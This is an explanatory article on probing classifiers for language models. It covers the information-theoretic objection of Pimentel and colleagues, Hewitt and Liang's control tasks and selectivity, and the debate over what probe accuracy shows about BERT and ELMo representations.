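# Can Probing Reveal Anything About a Language Model? The Information-Theoretic Objection and the Replies to It

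## What a probe is and how its results were read

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network's internal states contain. A researcher runs text through a trained language model, records the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. In early work the property was usually grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or which word is the subject of a sentence. A probe that predicts the property well counts as evidence that the model encodes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, dates the method's most productive years to 2016–2019 and still ranks probes among the most widely used tools for analysing networks.

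Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made the most radical challenge in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, arguing that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the model. Understanding their argument requires some knowledge of how probes work and a little information theory.

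### From a sentence to vectors

A language model learns to predict words from their context. It first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one. Each vector is a list of numbers, often around a thousand of them. At this stage, "love" has the same vector in every sentence.

A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind BERT (a 2018 Google model) and most language models since, each layer makes two additions to each token's vector. The first comes from an attention step, which draws on the vectors of other tokens and gives some more weight than others. The second comes from a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The vector at any layer is therefore the sum of the looked-up vector and everything these steps have added so far. ELMo, another 2018 model and the subject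 of much early probing, instead uses two layers that each read the sentence word by word in both directions. Both designs produce one vector per token per layer, called a representation.

Pimentel and colleagues show why context matters with the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second, and "love" changes from subject to object. "Love" is a noun in both, but it is a verb in "they love cheese", so its looked-up vector cannot determine its part of speech. Someone who sees only the vector for "love" at a later layer can tag the word reliably only if that vector contains information about the neighbouring words.

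### Training the probe

To build a part-of-speech probe, a researcher needs text that linguists have tagged by hand. A common choice is the Penn Treebank, whose standard training portion has about 950,000 words, each with one of 45 tags. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, saves the vector for every word at one layer, and pairs each vector with the word's tag. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the tags from the vectors and measures its accuracy as the share of words it tags correctly in sentences left out of training.

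The simplest probe is linear. It scores each tag with a weighted sum of the entries of the vector $h$ and converts the scores into probabilities using $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more layers of intermediate units between the vector and the scores, so it can also pick up combinations of entries that no weighted sum captures. A probe family is the set of classifiers from which training selects one, such as all linear classifiers or all MLPs of a given size.

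Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the language model frozen. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) explains that if training could also alter the model, it would rearrange the model's representations to suit the task, and the result would describe the altered network.

### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy counts correct answers. Information theory measures how uncertain someone is about the answer, and how far a clue reduces that uncertainty. The uncertainty about a tag $T$ before any clue is its entropy,

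$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

Suppose that "love" is a noun in half of its occurrences in some corpus and a verb in the other half. The entropy of its tag is then 1 bit, the worth of one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose further, to keep the arithmetic small, that the representation $R$ of "love" takes only two values, A and B, equally often. Nine in ten of the A cases are nouns, and nine in ten of the B cases are verbs. An observer who sees the value, and knows these proportions, still has some doubt left:

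$$H(T\mid R) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

This remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, $H(T\mid R)$. Mutual information is how much knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$, which is about 0.53 bits here.

With a real model, nobody knows the true proportions, so the probe has to estimate them. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag. If a probe in the toy case gives the likelier tag a probability of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9, its cross-entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.8 - 0.1\log_2 0.2$, about 0.52 bits. Cross-entropy is never lower than the conditional entropy, and the difference, 0.05 bits here, measures the probe's error. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the entropy therefore gives a lower bound on the true mutual information, here 0.48 bits.

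Pimentel and colleagues applied this to English text and multilingual BERT. The entropy of their 16 tags was 3.61 bits and the cross-entropy of their best probe was 0.23 bits, so the estimated mutual information between tag and representation is at least 3.38 bits.

One theorem about mutual information carries most of the later argument. The data-processing inequality states that for any function $c$,

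$$I(T;c(R)) \le I(T;R).$$

Pimentel and colleagues write, "Information can only be lost by processing data." Anyone who has $R$ can compute $c(R)$, so $c(R)$ cannot support a better guess about the tag than $R$ does. It may well support a worse one, because a function can map two different values to the same output. If $c$ maps A and B to the same symbol, all 0.53 bits are lost, and no further computation on that symbol can recover them. The theorem applies to an observer who knows the true distribution, and it does not account for how hard the guess is to compute.

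### From accuracy to "the model encodes syntax"

Early probing papers drew conclusions about what a network had learned directly from a classifier's score. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues froze the part of a translation network that reads the source sentence, trained a classifier to predict parts of speech from its vectors, and judged the vectors by how well the classifier performed. For *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), Matthew Peters and colleagues trained linear probes on language models with three different architectures. The probes predicted parts of speech with 97.2% to 97.4% accuracy. Based on these results and similar tests on phrase structure, they wrote that all the architectures "learn syntax".

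Researchers soon extended these claims to whole sentence structures. A parse tree links the words of a sentence by grammatical dependence, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store", although "store" is right next to it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a single linear transformation that made squared distances between word vectors match these tree distances across many sentences. They found good approximations for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, and took this as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the vectors. Tenney, Das and Pavlick concluded that BERT represents the steps of a traditional language-processing system in the expected order,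 with parts of speech first and links between mentions of the same person or thing last.

The inference from a probe's success to what a vector encodes is appealing because the probe's only input is the vector. Whatever lets it succeed on new sentences must be in the vector in some form. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) apply this inference to parts of speech in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. They state that if a classifier recovers parts of speech from a layer, the layer encodes them. Of the 147 probing-based studies whose outcomes they coded, 85% reported success.

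John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* distinguishes the hypothesis that interests researchers from the one a probe tests. Researchers are interested in whether a model developed a notion of, for example, part of speech without being taught it, and uses that notion to make its own predictions. The experiment tests whether a chosen family of probes, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can predict part of speech in new examples better from the model's representation than from some baseline representation. The second hypothesis can be true even if the first is false.

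Tenney and colleagues warned that observing a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used". They also reported that probing BERT's layer 0, where no token's vector has yet received information from its neighbours, gave the right part-of-speech tag for 89% of the tokens in their data. Most English words have one usual tag, so a probe that can identify the word can get most tags right by learning the usual tag for each. Graichen and colleagues found a different reason for caution. Some grammatical phenomena are clearly harder than others when researchers test what models do with sentences, for instance by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Probing studies report success at about the same rate for all these phenomena, which is odd if a probe's success tracks how well a model handles the grammar.

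### Structure in the vectors, or a task the probe has learned

Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave the best-known statement of this doubt in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. The second is possible because a probe is itself trained, on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In his blog post, Hewitt compares this to photography. We can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody infers from this that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

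Researchers were already comparing probes on trained networks with probes on networks with random weights. This comparison measures what training added to the representation, but does not directly measure how much the probe can do by itself. To measure that, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks, whose labels are meaningless by design. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with frequent tags drawn more often so that the overall mix resembled the real one. Every occurrence of the word then carries that tag. If "love" is assigned "preposition", it is a preposition in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". No language model could have learned these labels from its training text. A probe can score well only by identifying the word from its vector and recalling the word's arbitrary tag, and it can only guess the tags of words missing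 from its own training data.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo for a linear probe and for MLPs with one and two hidden layers, using the Penn Treebank. The table gives their percentages, first with common default settings (1,000 hidden units for the MLPs) and then with the MLPs limited to 10 hidden units and the linear probe's weight matrix limited to rank 10. Rounding sometimes makes the last digit of the selectivity differ from the result of subtracting the listed accuracies.

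| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The three default probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. On the control task, the MLPs learned nonsense labels almost as well as real ones, and even the linear probe got 71% of them right. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's extra tenth of a point may come from the probe's greater capacity rather than from more information in ELMo. They also found that commonly used probes were much larger than necessary, since cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by a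 tenth of a point. Dropout, a popular way of restraining a network by switching off random parts of it during training, worsened the two-layer MLP's selectivity, from 4.2 to 3.4. These results depend a good deal on settings, and Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, later reran the ELMo experiment with a measure meant to be less sensitive to them.

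A high control score shows that a probe could have reached a good result by memorising, but not whether it did so on the real task, where it may have had better clues. Hewitt and Liang looked for more direct evidence by training ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs and comparing their mistakes. The MLPs were better at the subtle distinction between adjectives and nouns in front of another noun. They were worse at names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", which they tended to tag as plural. Hewitt and Liang hypothesised that the MLPs were detecting "plural" and "proper noun" as separate signals and combining them themselves.

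Hewitt and Liang's second task makes the preference for simple probes harder to defend. For each word, the probe had to identify the word it depends on in the parse tree. The control version randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The one-layer MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than English syntax. The two-layer MLP scored 93.9% and 92.0%. The MLPs' lead on the real task is now between three and five points, which is a large gap to attribute to memorisation. Hewitt and Liang accepted that ELMo may hold some information about trees that a bilinear function cannot extract, and that a researcher might then reasonably choose an MLP.

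Selectivity also cast doubt on an accepted comparison between ELMo's layers. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters et al., 2018), the paper that introduced ELMo, reported that lower layers represent syntactic information better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer is closer to the looked-up word vectors, so it may be easier for a probe to identify the word from that layer, which alone would help with tagging. Hewitt says in his blog post that the results do not confirm this explanation, and that which layer represents parts of speech better is only an open question again.

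Researchers still use control tasks. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of how language models represent psychological properties of words, uses selectivity as its main measure. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and again found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs on average. Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection (singular or plural, past or present). For a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani interpret this low selectivity as a sign that surface correlations drive the accuracy. But a word's spelling nearly determines its dictionary form, so the real task requires the same kind of word lookup as the control task. Selectivity therefore can't rise much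 above zero, whatever the model represents.

Hewitt and Liang also noted briefly that if a representation keeps everything that was in the sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They took this as a reason to restrict the probe. Pimentel and colleagues based their case against probing mainly on the same observation. They also objected that control tasks penalise memorisation, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

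## The objection: a representation holds no more information than its sentence

Researchers often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about a property. Pimentel and colleagues took this literally and proposed that a probe estimates the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a property $T$, such as a word's part of speech, and the word's representation $R$. From this they concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. They also derived a theorem that they said makes the search for syntax in a model's vectors "nonsensical".

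### Why the best-performing probe is preferable

For each vector $r$, a probe gives every label $t$ a probability $q(t\mid r)$. The true probability $p(t\mid r)$ is unknown. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t\mid r)\log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the probe's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives a short proof of this standard result. In the toy case, where the true probability was 0.9 and the probe's was 0.8, the divergence is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.8)+0.1\log_2(0.1/0.2)$, which is about 0.05 bits, the same error as before.

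The link to mutual information takes one step of algebra. Pimentel and colleagues multiply and divide by $q$ inside the logarithm that defines the conditional entropy, and then split the result in two:

$$H(T\mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(t\mid r)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}\right] = H_q(T\mid R)-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

Here $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the true distribution. Since $I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$, it follows that

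$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]\;\ge\; H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound falls short by exactly the probe's average divergence. If two probes use the same vectors, the one with the lower cross-entropy gives the tighter bound. The mutual information cannot exceed the tags' entropy, which is 3.61 bits. For English and multilingual BERT, the bound is already 3.38 bits, so no probe, however large, could raise it by more than 0.23 bits.

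If the target is mutual information, a complex probe cannot find anything that is not in the vectors, apart from sampling error in the test data. This removes the usual worry about complex probes. A probe that memorises its training examples gives poor probabilities to new ones, which raises its cross-entropy and lowers the bound on mutual information. If it predicts new examples well, the vectors must contain information about the labels. A probe that is too simple can easily miss information that is there.

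Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues therefore called this a false dichotomy, at least if "or" is exclusive. They argued that the two are equivalent in information-theoretic terms. A probe learns the task by learning how the labels depend on the vectors, and it can only learn a dependence that exists.

### The theorem and its proof

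The theorem compares the representation with the sentence $S$ that produced it. BERT's vectors are a deterministic function of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that two different sentences, or two positions in one sentence, always give different vectors.

They call the assumption mild because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many sentences, while the space of real-valued vectors is uncountable. Even with vectors drawn at random from a bell curve, the probability that any two would be identical is zero. The argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and they did not test the assumption on BERT.

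Under this assumption BERT is injective, so there is an inverse function, $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$, that turns a sentence's vectors back into the sentence. Nobody needs to be able to compute it. Its existence is enough for the proof, which applies the data-processing inequality twice:

$$\begin{aligned} I(T;S) &\ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\\ &\ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S)))\\ &= I(T;S). \end{aligned}$$

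The first line holds because the vectors are a function of the sentence, and applying a function cannot add information. The second line holds for the same reason, with the inverse as the function. In the third line, undoing BERT has returned the original sentence. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so nothing in between can be smaller, and

$$I(T;S)=I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

By Theorem 1, the vectors carry exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does, and we know this before training a probe.

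The theorem concerns all of a sentence's vectors together, whereas a part-of-speech probe reads only one. The assumption that no vector ever recurs covers this case too. The vector for "love" in "greed can blind love" would then identify both the sentence and the word's position in it, so a perfect probe could tag the word from that vector as well as a perfect tagger could from the whole sentence.

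The proof is not specific to BERT. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same two steps to prove that any one-to-one function preserves mutual information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which each sentence is represented by a different whole number. That number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do. The same is true of the vectors from a network with random weights, and from every layer of a trained network, provided that different sentences always get different vectors. ELMo's first and second layers would therefore have to score the same, and in general mutual information cannot rank models, layers or stages of training.

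### Control functions and the gain

A researcher might still hope to learn something by comparing the representation with a baseline. BERT's vector for a word should hold more information than the word alone, even if it holds no more than the sentence. To measure the difference, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control function $c$ discards part of the information in the representation.

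The control functions they used discard the context in two steps. The first function, $\mathrm{id}$, maps each vector to the word it stands for, which is possible in principle because the vector identifies its sentence and position. The second, $e$, maps that word to a fixed vector that is the same in every sentence. In practice, researchers don't have to compute $\mathrm{id}$, because they have the text and can look up the word there. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this procedure is the familiar baseline comparison, with one probe trained on the contextual vectors and another on the fixed ones.

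The gain is the information that the control function removes:

$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R).$$

It also has a direct interpretation. Write $I(T;R\mid c(R))$ for the average number of bits that $R$ adds about $T$ for someone who already knows $c(R)$. The information in the pair can be split in two ways, depending on which member comes first:

$$I(T;R)+I(T;c(R)\mid R)=I(T;c(R))+I(T;R\mid c(R)).$$

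Since $c(R)$ is a function of $R$, the second term on the left is zero. The gain therefore equals $I(T;R\mid c(R))$, the information about $T$ that the representation adds to the control. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so this argument also proves the data-processing inequality, and lecture notes from UMass give the same proof.

Theorem 1 now removes BERT from the comparison. With perfect probes, $I(T;R)$ equals $I(T;S)$. If the control gives each word its own vector, $I(T;c(R))$ equals $I(T;W)$, where $W$ is the word. So

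$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;S)-I(T;W)=I(T;S\mid W).$$

This is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about a word's tag once the word is known. Suppose one word in five in some language is like "love" in the earlier example, a noun half the time and a verb the other half, and every other word has a single tag. Someone who knows only the word is left with 1 bit of uncertainty in a fifth of cases, or 0.2 bits on average. If the sentence always determines the tag, the gain is 0.2 bits, whether the representation comes from BERT, ELMo or the numbered sentences.

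Such a quantity can be estimated without a network. In an appendix, Pimentel and colleagues counted how often each word carried each tag in collections of hand-tagged text. Knowing the word left an average uncertainty about its tag of 0.26 bits in English and 0.06 bits in Czech and Finnish. They warn that such estimates are too low when data are scarce, because a word that occurs only once looks unambiguous. Accurate estimates would set an upper limit on the gain, because a sentence cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. In this sense, a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

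### Eleven languages and some impossible results

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless tested their estimate of the gain on multilingual BERT, a version of the model trained on many languages. They used hand-annotated text in eleven languages of varied types from the Universal Dependencies collection. The two tasks were part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling, in which the probe reads the vectors of a word and of the word it depends on, and names the relation between them, such as subject or object.

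Two control functions served as baselines. The first used fastText word vectors, which had already been learned from a large amount of text in the language. The second used one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, so the probe must learn everything else about it from the annotated examples.

Following their own advice, they used deep MLPs as probes. For each estimate they trained 50 models with randomly chosen numbers of layers, layer sizes and dropout rates, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set, and measured its cross-entropy on separate test data. The table gives cross-entropies and gains in bits, and each gain also as a percentage of the total entropy of the labels. The cross-entropies and the numbers of training words are for part-of-speech tagging.

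| Language | Training words | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Part-of-speech gain over fastText | Part-of-speech gain over one-hot | Dependency-label gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.44 (14.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.25 (7.6%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 (11.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
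| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.54 (17.1%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.26 (8.0%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 (27.0%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.74 (23.2%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.99 (31.4%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.51 (18.6%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
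| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 (17.1%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.22 (6.9%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in five languages, by at most 8.8%, and did worse in the other six, though the difference in Telugu was close to zero. For dependency labels, BERT did better in every language, by 1.2% to 12.2%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the word itself contains most of the information needed for tagging, so part of speech is a poor property for studying what context adds. They also concluded that multilingual BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

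The second conclusion depends on what the gain is compared with. The 12.2% for English dependency labels is a share of all the uncertainty about the label, and any word vector removes most of that uncertainty. The gain is not small compared with the uncertainty that fastText left. FastText left 1.00 bits and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of what remained. It also cut the error rate from 22% to 9%.

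The negative gains are stranger, because the true gain cannot be negative. They arise because each of the two cross-entropies includes its own probe's error. If $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is the average divergence of the probe that reads BERT and $\mathrm{KL}_c$ that of the probe that reads the control, then

$$\text{measured gain}=\mathcal{G}+\mathrm{KL}_c-\mathrm{KL}_R.$$

The measured gain falls below zero when the BERT probe's error exceeds the control probe's by more than the true gain. In Turkish, the measured gain was −0.13 bits, so the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger, ignoring sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. However, a shortage of data does not explain the whole pattern, because Marathi had the smallest training set and a positive gain, while Finnish had over 160,000 training words and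 a negative gain.

The equation also limits the advice to use the best-performing probe. Each probe gives a lower bound on one mutual information, but the difference between the two lower bounds does not bound the true gain. Improving the probe for BERT raises the measured gain, while improving the one for the control lowers it. Pimentel and colleagues show that the true gain lies between the measured gain minus $\mathrm{KL}_c$ and the measured gain plus $\mathrm{KL}_R$, but computing either divergence requires knowing the true distribution.

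The two baselines show roughly how large these errors are. As long as no two words share a fastText vector, fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word, so they carry the same information and the true gain over each is the same. Yet the measured gains in Tamil were −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors. The difference of 1.10 bits must come from the probes and their training data, along with some sampling error, since the Tamil test set has only about 2,000 words. A likely reason is that a one-hot probe has to guess the tags of words it never saw in training, whereas fastText gives similar vectors to similar words.

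### What follows for perfect probes, and what does not

By this argument, we can learn nothing about the representation from a probing result if the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information, the network is injective, and the probe is perfect. Pimentel and colleagues state the last condition explicitly in their discussion of the gain and in their conclusion.

Real probes do not meet it. Under Theorem 1, a probe's cross-entropy is

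$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid S)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right],$$

and the first term on the right is the same for every injective representation. If a probe does better on one layer than on another, or on a trained network than on an untrained one, the whole difference lies in the second term, which Pimentel and colleagues treat as estimation error. So if probe results contain anything about networks, it is in how closely a given probe, with given data, can approach the true distribution from one representation rather than another.

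Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that results like Hewitt and Liang's might mean that BERT makes syntactic information easier to extract, and that many advocates of simple probes had this in mind. They accepted that a simple probe may show whether the information has a structure that other parts of a system can easily use. They also wrote that a better representation should make its probe easier to learn. The functions in their proofs may be very hard to learn. A probe could learn a control function that assigns every word a random vector only if its training data contained every word in the vocabulary, and no such dataset exists for a language that keeps adding new words.

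They argued that no one had properly defined ease of extraction, with one possible exception that they mentioned in a footnote. The number of layers in a probe is an inadequate measure, they said, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. They left the definition to others and recommended that the field pursue it instead of arguing about the size of probes.

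Researchers have disputed the theorem less than the premise about what probing is for. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics and conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". Pimentel and Cotterell took a similar view of the earlier paper, which they had both co-written. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they wrote that it had analysed only the limit of unlimited data, where "there is no point in using pre-trained functions". Some current work starts from this position. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes how to study representations of the future in language models, grants that hidden states contain no knowledge absent from the complete input. Its stated aim is to find out how a model organises the information already there and whether the model uses it.

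### The case against control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agreed with Hewitt and Liang that probing needs controls, but objected to their control tasks. A control task gives a word the same label everywhere it appears, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context, and the result does not resemble natural language.

The control task also has a trivial best solution, a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. The table has no learned parameters, and it errs only on new words whose label is not the most common one. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to do so, since children learn words partly by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang had already described nearly the same ceiling on control accuracy. Both sides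 agree that the task measures memorisation, but they disagree about whether a good probe should be able to memorise.

They also disputed two of Hewitt and Liang's examples. The first was the MLPs' tendency to tag names like "Systems" as plural, which Hewitt and Liang had offered as a possible case of a probe combining signals on its own. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLPs made fewer mistakes overall, so researchers who use them will misread the representation less often. This does not fully answer Hewitt and Liang, because the MLPs' overall advantage was a tenth of a percentage point and the question was whether the network or the probe had combined the signals.

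The second example compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that reads ELMo's context-free word vectors. A one-layer MLP tagged 97.0% of words correctly from the second layer and 97.1% from the untrained network, but its selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and only 1.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that the probe could rely less on word identity in the trained layer and had to use something the network had learned. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the near-equal accuracies meant a more complex probe was needed. By their own theorem, however, a perfect probe would also do equally well on both, since both networks would preserve the whole sentence. They noted that a linear probe does score higher on ELMo's second layer (96.6% against 96.3%), but said this shows only that the information is perhaps more accessible there, which Hewitt and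 Liang could accept.

Later experiments also cast doubt on Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task. They had reasoned that no network could have learned random labels in advance. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*, using GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended on the probe alone, it should be the same for both models. But an MLP probe scored 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one, and a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%.

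Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate probe. They trained a sequence of vectors to put in front of the input so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. This scored 94.3% on real tags with the trained model but 13.1% with the random one, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so the method seems to learn very little by itself. Yet it scored 74.5% on the control task with the trained model, which made its selectivity of 19.8 the lowest of the three methods. Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret as a property of the probe, since control accuracy evidently depends on how easily a word can be identified from the model's vectors, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected when they compared ELMo's layers.

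Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks are also harder to design for properties of whole sentences, because there is no obvious counterpart to the word for the probe to memorise. Some researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when the researchers patch it into another run. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis, on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, did better on the real labels than on the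 shuffled ones. This test is narrower than Hewitt and Liang's, since it rules out one specific shortcut but does not measure how much the probe can memorise in general.

### Selectivity and gain compared

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with Pimentel and colleagues' own equations. They rearranged the formula for the cross-entropy:

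$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

They argued that cross-entropy can be low because mutual information is high, meaning that the representation is rich, or because the divergence is low, meaning that the probe has learned the task. They concluded that the dichotomy is valid after all.

This is only partly convincing. The divergence cannot be negative, so if the cross-entropy is far below $H(T)$, the mutual information must be high, whatever the probe has learned. A difference between two cross-entropies can indeed come from either term in the equation. But if Theorem 1 holds and both representations are injective, the mutual information is the same for both, and only the divergence can differ.

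Zhu and Rudzicz's second result concerns the two rival measures. They rewrote selectivity as a difference in cross-entropy, in place of the original difference in accuracy, so that they could compare it with the gain. Each measure then has an error of the same form, the probe's divergence on the real task minus its divergence on the control, with an added constant in the case of selectivity:

$$\Delta_{\text{selectivity}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control task}}+\text{constant},\qquad \Delta_{\text{gain}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control function}}.$$

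Both errors are small when the probe fits the real task and its control about equally well. Zhu and Rudzicz show that if the controls are also perfectly random, the errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the representation, and they call the two measures equivalent.

Perfect randomness here means that the control labels are independent of the representation, and that the control function's output is independent of the tag. The original controls satisfy neither condition. Hewitt and Liang's labels are random but fixed for each word, and a probe can recover the word from the vector, which is how linear probes got 71% of the labels right. FastText and one-hot vectors identify the word, and the word strongly predicts its tag. With these controls, one divergence measures how badly a probe memorises arbitrary labels, and the other measures how badly it predicts real tags from words alone.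 The two errors have the same form, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity and gain in practice. They trained MLPs to tag English, French and Spanish words from multilingual BERT's vectors, using over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the combinations by each measure. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Zhu and Rudzicz report that the measures "highly agree" because these correlations are similar to those between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same measure, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. The more natural conclusion is that all of these rankings are nearly unrelated. Belinkov's review nonetheless reports that the two measures are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically".

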